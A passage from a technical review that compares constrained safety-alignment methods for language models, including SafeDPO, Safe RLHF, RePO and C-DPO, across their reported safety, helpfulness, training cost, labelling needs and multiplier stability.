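The evidence from real models is less clear. DPO on the full dataset produced 55.4% safe responses without prior fine-tuning on safe responses, and 71.8% with it. Xu and colleagues attribute the increase to a closer match between the model and the data, but fine-tuning on safe responses also teaches safety directly. Before any DPO, the original model scored 41.6% and what appears to be the fine-tuned model scored 52.1%, so the direct effect of fine-tuning may account for more than half of the 16.4-point increase.

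### Newer comparisons on general tasks

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) ran the cleanest test of online sampling in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how often they updated the model that wrote the responses. The starting model wrote all the responses in the offline runs, while the current model wrote them at every update in the online runs. The prompts and the source of feedback stayed the same within each task. For comparison, they ran GRPO, a simpler relative of PPO that scores several responses to a prompt against one another.

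| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | Arena-Hard score | Math500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21.3% | 27.8 | 47.4% |
| Offline DPO | 38.3% | 38.2 | 53.7% |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 59.4% | 43.0 | 57.2% |
| Online DPO | 60.1% | 50.4 | 58.7% |
| GRPO | 55.0% | 54.3 | 58.1% |

GPT-4o judged the first two tests, which use ordinary requests, and a program checked the mathematics. Offline DPO scored clearly lower on all three, although its training responses came from its own starting model. Online DPO and GRPO scored similarly, so fresh responses mattered more here than the choice between the two losses. Refreshing every ten updates usually gave most of the benefit. The online models learned to write longer answers, which the reward model scores too highly, but AlpacaEval's win rate corrects for length.

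*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) also finds that iterated DPO consistently beats offline DPO, and that a separately trained preference model scores new responses more accurately than a DPO model's implied preferences do. SafeDPO has no separate preference model, which makes it simpler but unable to label new responses.

Online training can outperform offline training even when both use the same amount of feedback, at least outside language. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) compares online and offline DPO on a protein-structure model, using the same number of scored samples for each. With 100 samples, the difference was negligible. With 1,000, online DPO reached a mean structural similarity of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. Offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every sample budget.

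Online training has more difficulty outperforming offline training when both use the same amount of computation. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), a study of school mathematics, online reinforcement learning did slightly worse than the best offline methods on a 0.5-billion-parameter model and used 46 times as much computation. At 1.5 billion parameters, it scored 58.0%, compared with about 50% for DPO, because the larger model solved enough problems for its own correct answers to become useful training data. The gains hardly carried over to general reasoning, where all the methods scored within half a point of one another.

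Other evidence suggests that offline training can match online training without new responses. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) found that online versions of DPO and two other methods had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of the offline versions. The gap disappeared on the same offline data when they regularly replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the model being trained and limited how much each token's probability ratio could count. So part of the apparent benefit of online sampling may come from updating the reference model, which iterated DPO also does.

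Their result holds only if the starting model is already fairly likely to write the offline responses. Alpaca-7B wrote the responses for the first round of Safe RLHF, so it probably comes closer to meeting this condition than newer models do. That could be one reason why SafeDPO did well in Kim and colleagues' study but damaged several newer models in Cherednichenko and Klypa's.

*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that offline methods remain worth developing, especially those that go beyond the original DPO loss. Theory is also inconclusive. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs a case in which online DPO finds a better model than offline DPO, but standard RLHF does not.

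### RePO and the form of the limit

Rectified policy optimization (RePO) sets a limit on harm, which none of these newer experiments does. Peng and colleagues, who developed RePO, compare it with both Safe RLHF and SACPO. It is an online method that uses PPO but aims to make every response safe. It splits each batch into safe and unsafe responses by the sign of their cost, then trains only for helpfulness on the safe ones and also penalizes cost on the unsafe ones. RePO's multiplier can rise to an upper limit during training but never falls.

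With RePO, the main methods fill a two-by-two table.

| | Limit on the average cost | Limit on every response |
|---|---|---|
| Online | Safe RLHF | RePO |
| Offline | SACPO | SafeDPO |

SafeDPO and Safe RLHF differ in both sampling and the limit, so comparing them can't separate the two effects. Peng and colleagues tested every method here except SafeDPO. They used the v1.0 models to score reward and cost on the PKU-SafeRLHF test set, and GPT-4o to judge safety on about 500 prompts, most of them from other datasets. They measured helpfulness as the change in reward from the starting model.

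| Starting model | Method | Helpfulness | Safe, v1.0 cost model | Safe, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF (downloaded) | −0.71 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO (downloaded) | −0.19 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

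RePO was the safest model in both groups under both evaluators. RePO and Safe RLHF were graded by the same scorers they trained against, but GPT-4o, which supplied no training signal, also rated RePO well ahead. Peng and colleagues attribute RePO's lead over Safe RLHF to its stricter limit. The limit probably explains most of the lead, but on Llama-3.2-3B they also gave RePO a learning rate 2.5 times as high as Safe RLHF's.

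If a stricter limit makes online training this much safer, it may also explain much of SafeDPO's safety lead over Safe RLHF. A rough comparison across the two studies also suggests this. On PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, the v1.0 cost model classified 96.1% of RePO's responses and 96.0% of SafeDPO's as safe, up from 44% and 45% for their starting models. RePO's figure is more likely to be inflated because RePO trained against that cost model. Training RePO and SafeDPO from the same starting model and grading both with other scorers would test the effect of online sampling much better than another comparison with Safe RLHF.

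### Shared starting models and downloaded checkpoints

Peng and colleagues' results also show that using a downloaded baseline can change which method looks safer. GPT-4o rated SACPO 8 points safer than Safe RLHF when they compared downloaded models, but Safe RLHF was 21 points safer when they trained both from the same Llama-3.2-3B model. Wachi and colleagues' claim that SACPO beats Safe RLHF relies on downloaded Beaver models. The same claim for C-DPO also relies on them, with the further problem that the base models differ.

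The reversal does not prove that Safe RLHF is better. For SACPO, Peng and colleagues reused settings from the 7B experiments, equivalent to λ = 4. The resulting model was the most helpful of the three, but its average cost was 4.12, well above the limit of zero. A larger λ might have made it safer. A downloaded checkpoint has at least been tuned by its developers.

Kim and colleagues' comparison is stronger because SafeDPO and Safe RLHF start from the same model and were each trained three times with different random seeds. Under the unified scorers, the average cost was −6.23 for SafeDPO and −2.66 for Safe RLHF, a gap of more than five standard errors. The average rewards were 1.04 and 0.39, a gap of only about two standard errors, which is weak evidence with three runs each. The Safe RLHF model in their main results was better than its three-run average on both measures, so an unlucky run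 does not explain why it did worse than SafeDPO.

Starting both methods from the same model can still favor one of them. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, extra fine-tuning on safe responses raised DPO's share of safe answers by 16 percentage points. It raised PPO's share by only 0.1 points, partly because that share was already near 100%. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned their shared model on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K before training with either method, which may have helped SafeDPO more than Safe RLHF. Rerunning both methods from Alpaca-7B without this fine-tuning would show how much of SafeDPO's lead depends on it.

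## Training time, memory and labelling

SafeDPO trained about 25 times as fast as Safe RLHF when Kim and colleagues timed both on a machine with 16 A100 GPUs. This appears to be the only detailed timing comparison between an offline constrained method and Safe RLHF.

| Stage | Safe RLHF | SafeDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Training the reward model | 1,121 s | not needed |
| Training the cost model | 1,122 s | not needed |
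| Training the language model | 32,957 s | 1,388 s |
| Total | 35,200 s | 1,388 s |

Safe RLHF took 9 hours and 47 minutes to train, and SafeDPO took 23 minutes. If all 16 GPUs were busy throughout, that is about 156 GPU-hours for Safe RLHF and 6 for SafeDPO. Training the reward and cost models took only 6% of Safe RLHF's time, so even a developer who downloaded them would need about 24 times as long for Safe RLHF as for SafeDPO.

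These times exclude the fine-tuning of the shared starting model, which Kim and colleagues trained for three passes over PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. Including it would add the same time to both methods and lower the ratio. If the fine-tuning took as long as SafeDPO's own training, for example, the ratio would fall to about 13.

The times also exclude data collection and hyperparameter search. Training SafeDPO once at each of the six margins that Kim and colleagues tried would take about 2 hours and 20 minutes in total. Because 25 SafeDPO runs fit into the time of one Safe RLHF run, researchers can tune SafeDPO much more thoroughly in the same time.

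If a GPU-hour costs $2, SafeDPO saves about $300 per run. This saving matters to a university group that needs dozens of runs, but much less to a company training a single 7B model.

### Where the time and memory go

Most of the extra time probably goes into generating responses. A language model generates one token at a time, so a 500-token response takes about 500 sequential steps, whereas training on a stored response can process all the tokens at once. Safe RLHF has to generate new responses throughout training, and the reward and cost models have to score them before each update. Kim and colleagues give this as the main reason for the difference, but they do not say how much of the 32,957 seconds went into generation, scoring or updates.

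Safe RLHF also uses six networks while training the language model, compared with two for SafeDPO. Both methods use the model being trained and a reference model. Safe RLHF adds a reward model, a cost model and two value networks, which PPO uses to estimate expected reward and cost.

The value networks account for most of Safe RLHF's extra memory use, because they are trained alongside the language model. A common setup needs about 16 bytes per trained parameter, for the weights, gradients and optimizer data, and 2 bytes per frozen parameter. With 7 billion parameters per network, Safe RLHF would need about 378 GB for its three trained and three frozen networks, and SafeDPO would need about 126 GB for one of each. The text being processed takes up further memory. Software can reduce GPU memory use by moving some of this data to the computer's main memory.

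Du and colleagues ran most of their PD-DPO experiments on a single 96 GB GPU and write that Beaver-v3's training could not run on one. They report that Dai and colleagues used eight 80 GB GPUs.

Du and colleagues attribute PD-DPO's lower memory use to training two models instead of Safe RLHF's three. Their count omits Safe RLHF's two value networks. The number of models trained is also a poor guide to memory use, because models trained one after another don't have to be in memory together. A second DPO run therefore adds training time without raising peak memory use.

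### Labels

Safe RLHF uses three kinds of human label: which response is more helpful, which is more harmless, and whether each response is safe. SafeDPO does not use the harmlessness comparisons. SACPO, PeCAN and the fixed-λ versions of PD-DPO use both comparisons but not the safety labels. C-DPO and MoCAN take their preferences from reward and cost models, so they depend indirectly on all three kinds of label.

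Leaving out the harmlessness comparisons could save more money than the faster training does. If each comparison took an annotator 15 seconds, the 27,000 in the training set would take about 112 hours and cost about £1,000 at the £9 an hour that Kim and colleagues paid their own raters. But nobody saved this money in the published experiments, because PKU-SafeRLHF-30K already contains every label.

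The saving also does not depend on training offline. Safe RLHF could train its cost model on safe-or-unsafe labels alone, although the model would then learn less about which of two unsafe responses is worse. PPO does not need people to label the responses it samples, because the reward and cost models score them. The extra labelling for Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3 came from repeating the whole cycle with new attacks and annotations, which a developer could also do with DPO.

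Du and colleagues' results suggest that some methods may need far fewer helpfulness labels. They trained PD-DPO's helpfulness model on as little as 1% of the data, or about 270 pairs, and then ran the safety step at λ = 3. The final model's average reward was only 0.83 points lower than with all the pairs, and its harmlessness was 1.5 higher. Either a few hundred pairs are enough, or the helpfulness step contributes little at this λ. A run with the same settings and no helpfulness data would help distinguish these explanations.

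### Settings to tune

SafeDPO adds one setting to ordinary DPO, the margin. For Safe RLHF, Kim and colleagues list at least eight:

- the learning rate and number of passes for the reward and cost models
- the value networks' learning rate, PPO's cap on each update, and the weight of the loss on the original fine-tuning data
- the limit on harm, the starting value of λ, and its step size

DPO still requires carefully chosen settings. Du and colleagues used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ for PD-DPO, 30 times the rate in SafeDPO's published settings.

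Offline methods that adjust λ during training reintroduce the last three settings on the list. C-DPO starts at λ = 0.5 with a step size of 0.04, while the adaptive version of PD-DPO starts at 2 with a step size of 0.5. Du and colleagues set PD-DPO's limit on harm to 1.495 instead of zero, after trying other values. Raising the limit from 1.495 to 1.5 raised the average reward from −9.96 to −4.26 and lowered harmlessness from −3.05 to −4.54. If results are this sensitive to the limit, a developer may need many runs to find a good one.

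These figures may contain an error, however. The fixed λ = 3 model scored far better on both measures on the same test set (0.14 for reward and 10.60 for harmlessness), yet Du and colleagues describe the adaptive version as a significant improvement.

Du and colleagues criticize SACPO for requiring the user to know the right λ in advance. The fixed-λ versions of PD-DPO have the same requirement. MoCAN and PeCAN avoid it by calculating λ from the chosen limit, but must generate many responses to do so.

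### Offline methods that still generate text

The methods differ greatly in how much training and sampling they need.

| Method | Training of language models | Reward and cost models | Responses sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDPO | One DPO run | None | None |
| SACPO | Two DPO runs | None | None |
| PD-DPO, fixed λ | Two DPO runs | None | None |
| PD-DPO, adaptive | Two DPO runs, then 20 more steps | Downloaded cost model | Some from the current model, to update λ |
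| MoCAN | One DPO run | Both, downloaded | 128,000 from the reference model |
| PeCAN | Three DPO runs | None | Many from the reference model |
| C-DPO | 15 DPO runs | Both, downloaded | 60,000 from successive models |
| Safe RLHF | PPO | Both, trained first | New responses throughout training |

Liu and colleagues call C-DPO computationally efficient because it ran on a single 40 GB A100. This shows that it needs little memory, but not that it trains quickly, and they report no training times for C-DPO or Safe RLHF. One GPU was enough largely because they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights. LoRA also works with PPO, so part of the memory reduction does not come from replacing PPO with DPO.

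C-DPO runs DPO 15 times and samples 4,000 responses after each run to update λ. Each run takes up to 3,000 steps with 16 pairs per step, so 15 full runs would process 720,000 pairs, counting repeats. SafeDPO processes at most 81,000 pairs in its three passes over PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. At the speed Kim and colleagues measured for SafeDPO, C-DPO's 15 full runs would take about 3.4 hours on their machine, roughly a third of Safe RLHF's total. This estimate excludes sampling time and ignores differences in text length and any time saved by LoRA.

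Some of that work was unnecessary in hindsight. λ settled at around 0.4, and Liu and colleagues found the best model in the eighth and ninth rounds. They scored the training responses once and reused the scores in every round, so relabelling the pairs for a new λ took almost no extra work.

Timings that rely on downloaded reward and cost models leave out the time needed to train them. Kim and colleagues found that training the two took about 10 GPU-hours, more than SafeDPO's entire run. A developer working in a new language or with a different definition of harm might have no suitable models to download.

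Huang and colleagues sampled about twice as many responses for MoCAN as Liu and colleagues did for C-DPO. But all of MoCAN's responses come from the fixed reference model, so a developer can generate them in one batch and reuse them for any limit on harm. If the developer also had to train the reward and cost models, MoCAN would take about an hour on Kim and colleagues' machine, plus sampling time.

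SACPO and fixed-λ PD-DPO take the least training time after SafeDPO. Each needs two runs, which would take about 46 minutes in total if each run were as long as SafeDPO's. A developer who already has a model trained for helpfulness can skip the first run, as Du and colleagues point out for PD-DPO. Wachi and colleagues' P-SACPO lets developers try different compromises between helpfulness and safety without new training for each one.

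The adaptive version of PD-DPO needs less than an hour of extra training on four GPUs. This suggests that a small amount of sampling from the current model is practical, at least when training starts from a nearly finished model.

### BFPO's claim of a tenfold saving

Zhang and colleagues claim that BFPO matches the safety of methods that rely heavily on human labour while using less than 10% of the computing, prompting and annotation. They compare it with the finished models Beaver-v3 and Llama 2, Meta's chat model. They list 300,000 training examples and three rounds of training for Beaver, and a million examples and six rounds for Llama 2. BFPO used 30,000 examples and one round, and had a higher average safety score than both models.

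The comparison covers data and rounds but not GPU time. The 30,000 examples counted for BFPO are only its safety data. BFPO also used 30,000 helpfulness examples, so its total of 60,000 is a fifth of Beaver's.

Zhang and colleagues report that BFPO training took about six hours on four A100s, after another six hours of supervised fine-tuning. The BFPO stage therefore took about 24 GPU-hours, which is 15% of Kim and colleagues' 156 GPU-hours for one round of Safe RLHF and would be 5% of the roughly 469 needed for three rounds. The claim about computing is thus plausible against Beaver-v3 but probably too strong against a single round of Safe RLHF. This is only a rough check, because the studies used different models and data.

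The claim about annotation is true only for developers who can reuse public data. BFPO needed no new labels because its training used PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset already labelled by the group that developed Safe RLHF.

A second experiment is better evidence that offline training needs few resources. Zhang and colleagues had a chat model, Zephyr-7B, write two responses to each of 9,000 harmful prompts. A safety classifier and a ranking model labelled the responses in place of human annotators, leaving 1,500 training examples. About ten minutes of BFPO training on four A100s raised the share of harmless answers from 63% to 89% without lowering the model's helpfulness score. The ten minutes exclude generating and labelling the 18,000 responses. Because the model wrote these responses itself, the experiment also shows that sampling once before training can be effective and need few resources.

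### Whether the 25-fold gap still holds

Kim and colleagues' setup may have slowed Safe RLHF. They reduced its batch size to 8 to avoid running out of memory, while Du and colleagues list 16 per GPU for Beaver-v3. A GPU has to read all of a model's weights to generate each token, but it can do this once for the whole batch, so generating 8 responses can take nearly as long as generating 16. With more memory or a more efficient setup, the same PPO training would probably have finished sooner.

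Software for online training has also improved. Many current systems generate text with a separate program built for speed, such as vLLM. If generation took 80% of Safe RLHF's policy training time and became ten times faster, the total training time would fall from 35,200 seconds to about 11,500, still eight times SafeDPO's. Even if generation took no time, Safe RLHF would take about six times as long as SafeDPO. The ratio would fall further only if generation had taken more than 80% of policy training time or the other steps also became faster.

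Replacing PPO with GRPO could shrink the memory gap further. GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several responses to the same prompt, has no value networks, so Safe RLHF would need only one trained network and three frozen ones. That would take about 154 GB by the earlier estimate, compared with SafeDPO's 126 GB. None of the five main comparisons with Safe RLHF included this change.

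## Training stability

The offline papers describe PPO as unstable and give this as a second reason to avoid it, besides the computing resources it requires. Instability can mean at least three things: repeated runs with different random seeds produce noticeably different models, the multiplier λ keeps swinging instead of settling, or training damages the model's writing.

There is little evidence on training stability. Liu and colleagues write that constrained PPO "suffers from the instability of reinforcement learning", but they cite earlier work for the claim and did not train a PPO model themselves. Huang and colleagues also call methods that adjust λ during training "often unstable". Both groups downloaded Beaver-v1 already trained, so their results don't show how stable its training was. Only Kim and colleagues appear to have repeated the training of both Safe RLHF and an offline method.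 The Liu and Dai groups each plotted λ over a training run.

### Differences between repeated runs

Kim and colleagues trained SafeDPO and Safe RLHF three times each and scored the models with the unified reward and cost models. The table gives means and standard errors.

| Method | Helpfulness | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDPO | 4.38 ± 0.11 | −6.23 ± 0.13 |
| Safe RLHF | 3.25 ± 0.54 | −2.66 ± 0.63 |

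Multiplying a standard error by √3 gives the standard deviation between single runs. For average cost, it is 1.10 for Safe RLHF and 0.23 for SafeDPO. For helpfulness, it is 0.93 for Safe RLHF and 0.19 for SafeDPO. Safe RLHF's results therefore varied almost five times as much as SafeDPO's on both measures.

Three runs are enough to support SafeDPO's lead in safety, but hardly enough to compare how much the two methods' results vary between runs. If both methods were equally variable, their standard deviations would still differ by a factor of five or more about 8% of the time. The 95% interval for the ratio of the standard deviations runs from about 0.8 to 30.

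SafeDPO may also vary more than it did across these three runs, since the paper reports two helpfulness scores for it that differ by more than 0.19, the difference between seeds.

The test also leaves out some sources of variation. All the runs started from the same fine-tuned model, and Kim and colleagues do not say whether they trained new reward and cost models for each Safe RLHF run. Those models start with a randomly initialized output layer, so retraining them could make results vary more between runs.

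Dai and colleagues reduced this kind of variation by selecting checkpoints that were well trained but not yet over-optimized. Kim and colleagues do not describe doing this. If they always used the final model, some of the variation between Safe RLHF runs may reflect how over-optimized each run was by the end.

The reduced batch size may not explain why Kim and colleagues' Safe RLHF runs varied. Dai and colleagues trained Beaver-v1 with 16 responses per GPU on eight GPUs and accumulated four batches before each update, for a total of 512 responses per update. Kim and colleagues used a batch size of 8 on a machine with 16 GPUs. If the 8 is per GPU, as in their DPO settings, and they also accumulated four batches, they had 512 responses per update too, so the batch size does not explain the variation. If the 8 is the total, each update averaged over 8 responses instead of 512 and was about eight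 times as noisy. The per-GPU reading fits their explanation better, since they reduced the batch size to avoid running out of memory.

This variation also affects comparisons that use one model per method. In Kim and colleagues' main results, SACPO's average cost under the unified cost model was 0.71 points lower than Safe RLHF's. That difference is smaller than the standard deviation across Safe RLHF runs, so another seed could easily have reversed the order.

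### How λ moved in Safe RLHF

Under Safe RLHF's update rule, λ changes more slowly when it is small. For small steps, each update lowers 1/λ by about α times the violation (the average cost minus the limit). With Beaver-v1's α of 0.01 and a steady violation of 2, λ needs about 42 steps to rise from 1 to 6, but about 200 to rise from 0.2 to 1. A model that has met the limit for a long time will have a small λ, so λ will be slow to rise if the model becomes unsafe again.

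Dai and colleagues plot λ and the moving average of cost for Beaver-v1 over about 300 steps. The λ axis reaches 6, and the cost axis runs from −6 to 2. They use the plot to show that λ decreases once the model satisfies the cost limit.

The plot shows that the mechanism responds, but it doesn't show that training converged. At the exact solution, either λ is zero or the average cost equals the limit. Neither seems true of Beaver-v1, whose average cost was far below its limit when Liu and colleagues tested it. One possible reason is that the learning rate declined over the run, so by the time λ had come down, the model may have been changing too slowly to become less cautious.

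Dai and colleagues' stronger evidence for an adaptive λ comes from comparing it with seven fixed weights on cost. Weights of 0.01 and 0.5 favoured helpfulness too much, and weights of 5, 10 and 100 favoured harmlessness too much. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but those models still improved on Alpaca-7B less than Safe RLHF did.

It is surprising that the fixed weights did worse than the adaptive method, because in theory a fixed weight equal to the right λ has the same optimum. The best weight may lie between the values tested, or a changing λ may help the model get closer to the optimum in a limited number of steps. The KL penalty could also contribute. In Safe RLHF it grows with λ, and at λ = 2 it is three times as strong as a single penalty with the same β. If the fixed-weight runs used a single penalty, their models were freer to drift from the reference model and exploit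 errors in the scorers.

### How λ moved in C-DPO

In C-DPO, λ started at 0.5 and settled at around 0.4 within 15 rounds. This is a good result, but λ started close to its final value, so the run does not show what would happen from a poor starting value.

Liu and colleagues' test results suggest why λ settled. As λ rises, average cost falls by roughly 33 points per unit below 0.4 and 15 points per unit above it. If λ is slightly too high or too low, C-DPO's step size of 0.04 corrects between 60% and 130% of the error in one round, so the remaining error is smaller than before.

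A larger step, such as 0.2, would have been risky because each correction would be at least three times the error, and λ would swing more widely from one round to the next. C-DPO's rule for choosing its final model also protects against a bad last round.

The adaptive version of PD-DPO looks less stable, because its scores changed sharply when Du and colleagues raised the limit on harm by only 0.005. With their step size of 0.5, that increase directly changes each update of λ by 0.0025, for a total of 0.05 over 20 updates. Unless the published figures contain an error, the two runs probably differed by chance or because training magnified a tiny initial difference.

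### Why the updates can oscillate

Li, Ju and Shroff give an example that can be worked through by hand in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*. A model can give only two answers to a prompt, a useful but risky one with a reward of 1 and a safe but useless one with a reward of 0. The model may give the risky answer at most 30% of the time. The reference model gives it exactly 30% of the time, so the best model is the reference model, with λ = 1.

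Suppose training starts there, but with λ = 0. Let p be the probability of the risky answer and d the change in its log-odds since the start. With their β of 0.05 and step sizes of 0.6, each step makes two changes, both based on the values from the previous step:

- d increases by 0.6 · (1 − λ − 0.05d)
- λ increases by 0.6 · (p − 0.3), but cannot fall below zero

| Step | Probability of the risky answer | λ |
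|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0 |
| 3 | 70% | 0.25 |
| 6 | 83% | 1.09 |
| 9 | 65% | 1.98 |
| 12 | 18% | 2.32 |
| 20 | 0.7% | 1.12 |
| 25 | 2% | 0.24 |
| 30 | 34% | 0 |

With no penalty at first, the model quickly moves towards the risky answer. λ passes its correct value of 1 around step 6 but keeps rising while the model violates the limit. By the time the model is safe, λ is above 2, which drives the probability of the risky answer almost to zero. λ then falls back to zero, and the cycle repeats.

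The probability of the risky answer averages 28% over the first 30 steps, close to the 30% limit, but few individual steps are near that limit. Standard theory for this kind of method often guarantees only that such an average converges. This guarantee is of little use to developers, who normally release the last model rather than an average of all of them.

A large step size for λ amplifies the oscillation, while the KL penalty dampens it by pulling the model back towards the reference model. Near the solution in this example, the oscillation shrinks if the λ step times the variance of the safety score (0.21) is less than β, which means a step below about 0.24. That threshold does not apply to real training, where costs vary far more between responses.

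The order of the updates also affects stability. If λ is updated using the model's new probability instead of the previous one, the swings shrink even with a step of 0.6, from a first peak of 75% to a second of 62%. Dai and colleagues describe their updates as alternating, but their equations use the previous model's cost to update λ. They also estimate that cost with a moving average, which adds a further delay.

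### Two proposed remedies

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, propose optimizing the model for the current λ before changing λ. In the two-answer example, with a λ step of 0.2 and an exactly optimal model in each round, λ rises from 0 to 0.998 in eight rounds. With the simultaneous updates above and the same λ step, swings near the solution would take about 290 steps to halve. Comparing eight rounds with 290 steps overstates the benefit of optimizing the model first, because each round may require a full training run.

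Zhang and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on MoCAN, show theoretically that their method can find the best constrained model, up to a gap that depends on what the language model can represent. They intend the further rounds to correct the error that calculating λ only once can leave in an actual language model. They describe the method as effective, based on experiments on PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF.

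C-DPO already works in nearly the same way, with a full DPO run for each value of λ. Li, Ju and Shroff classify it as a method that takes only a few training steps between updates of λ, but it can take thousands. They object that repeated training takes a lot of compute, and that no real training run finds the exact best model for a given λ.

Their alternative updates the model and λ together, but it updates λ using a prediction of the next violation, which is twice the current violation minus the previous one. If the average cost has just fallen from 3 to 2, with a limit of zero, λ changes as if the cost were 1. λ therefore stops rising before the model has fully met the limit. In the two-answer example, this change alone makes the swings near the solution halve about every 50 steps, instead of doubling about every 30 as they would with the ordinary updates.

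Li, Ju and Shroff prove that the final model converges to the exact solution if training can choose any distribution over responses. For a neural network, they prove that the final model comes within some distance of the solution, and that this distance depends on the errors in each update. The full method uses predicted changes in both the model and λ. Their language-model experiment used ordinary PPO for the model and the modified update only for λ, so the proof does not exactly cover what they tested.

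The experiment trained the reproduced Alpaca-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K with the v1.0 reward and cost models. The new method satisfied the limit with competitive reward, while the ordinary method became less safe by the end of training. In a later evaluation with the same reward and cost models, the new method was better on both reward and safety. The paper presents these results as plots, without a table of scores.

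The experiment was a stress test, with settings chosen to make the ordinary method unstable. It used a λ step size of 0.5, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 in Safe RLHF, and a learning rate for the language model about five times as high. The results show that the modified update is more stable under aggressive settings, but they are not evidence that Safe RLHF oscillates with its published settings.

Both remedies can be used in online or offline training. SafeDPO, SACPO and MoCAN avoid this kind of oscillation because they do not update λ while the model trains, and PPO with a fixed weight would avoid it too. C-DPO and the adaptive version of PD-DPO can oscillate even though they are offline methods.

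### Damage to the model's writing

SafeDPO has no λ that must stabilize during training, but a large safety margin can make the model less helpful. Kim and colleagues report that helpfulness fell at a margin of 50, although they give no score. They recommend margins of 0 to 10.

At β = 0.1 and a margin of 50, the loss pushes a safe and an unsafe response apart at more than half its maximum strength until the gap between their log-probabilities has widened by 500. Suppose the safe response has 100 tokens and the reference model gives each a probability of about 37%. Its log-probability is then −100 and cannot rise above zero, so making the safe response more likely can add at most 100 to the gap. The other 400 must come from making the unsafe response less likely. If that response also has 100 tokens, its tokens must become about 55 times less likely on average.

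At this margin, training mostly suppresses rejected text. Kim and colleagues compare this to unlikelihood training, which directly lowers the probability of unwanted text and can make a model's writing degenerate. With a margin of 10, the required gap is only 100, and raising the probability of the safe response could in principle produce that gap by itself.

In practice, DPO can lower the probability of the preferred response as well as the rejected one, even without a margin. If training raises the preferred response's log-probability by 20 and lowers the rejected one's by 20, the gap widens by 40 and the loss at β = 0.1 is 0.018. The loss is the same if the preferred response falls by 20 and the rejected one by 60. Two answers to the same prompt often share words and phrases, so suppressing the rejected response can also suppress parts of the preferred one.

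Cherednichenko and Klypa's 2026 results for Gemma-2 show both this effect and a large loss of general knowledge under SafeDPO. The two may have a common cause, but the study's high learning rate could have contributed to both.

A loss with a finite target gap should reduce the problem, and Kim and colleagues suggest trying one modelled on IPO. The resulting model may be less safe, since models trained with plain IPO in Cherednichenko and Klypa's tests were more helpful than those trained with SafeDPO but much less safe.

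Safe RLHF needs its own protection against bad writing. Dai and colleagues penalized repetition when sampling responses and added a loss on the original fine-tuning answers, weighted 8 in the first round, 2 in the second and 1 in the third. Beaver-v3 could still get stuck repeating itself.
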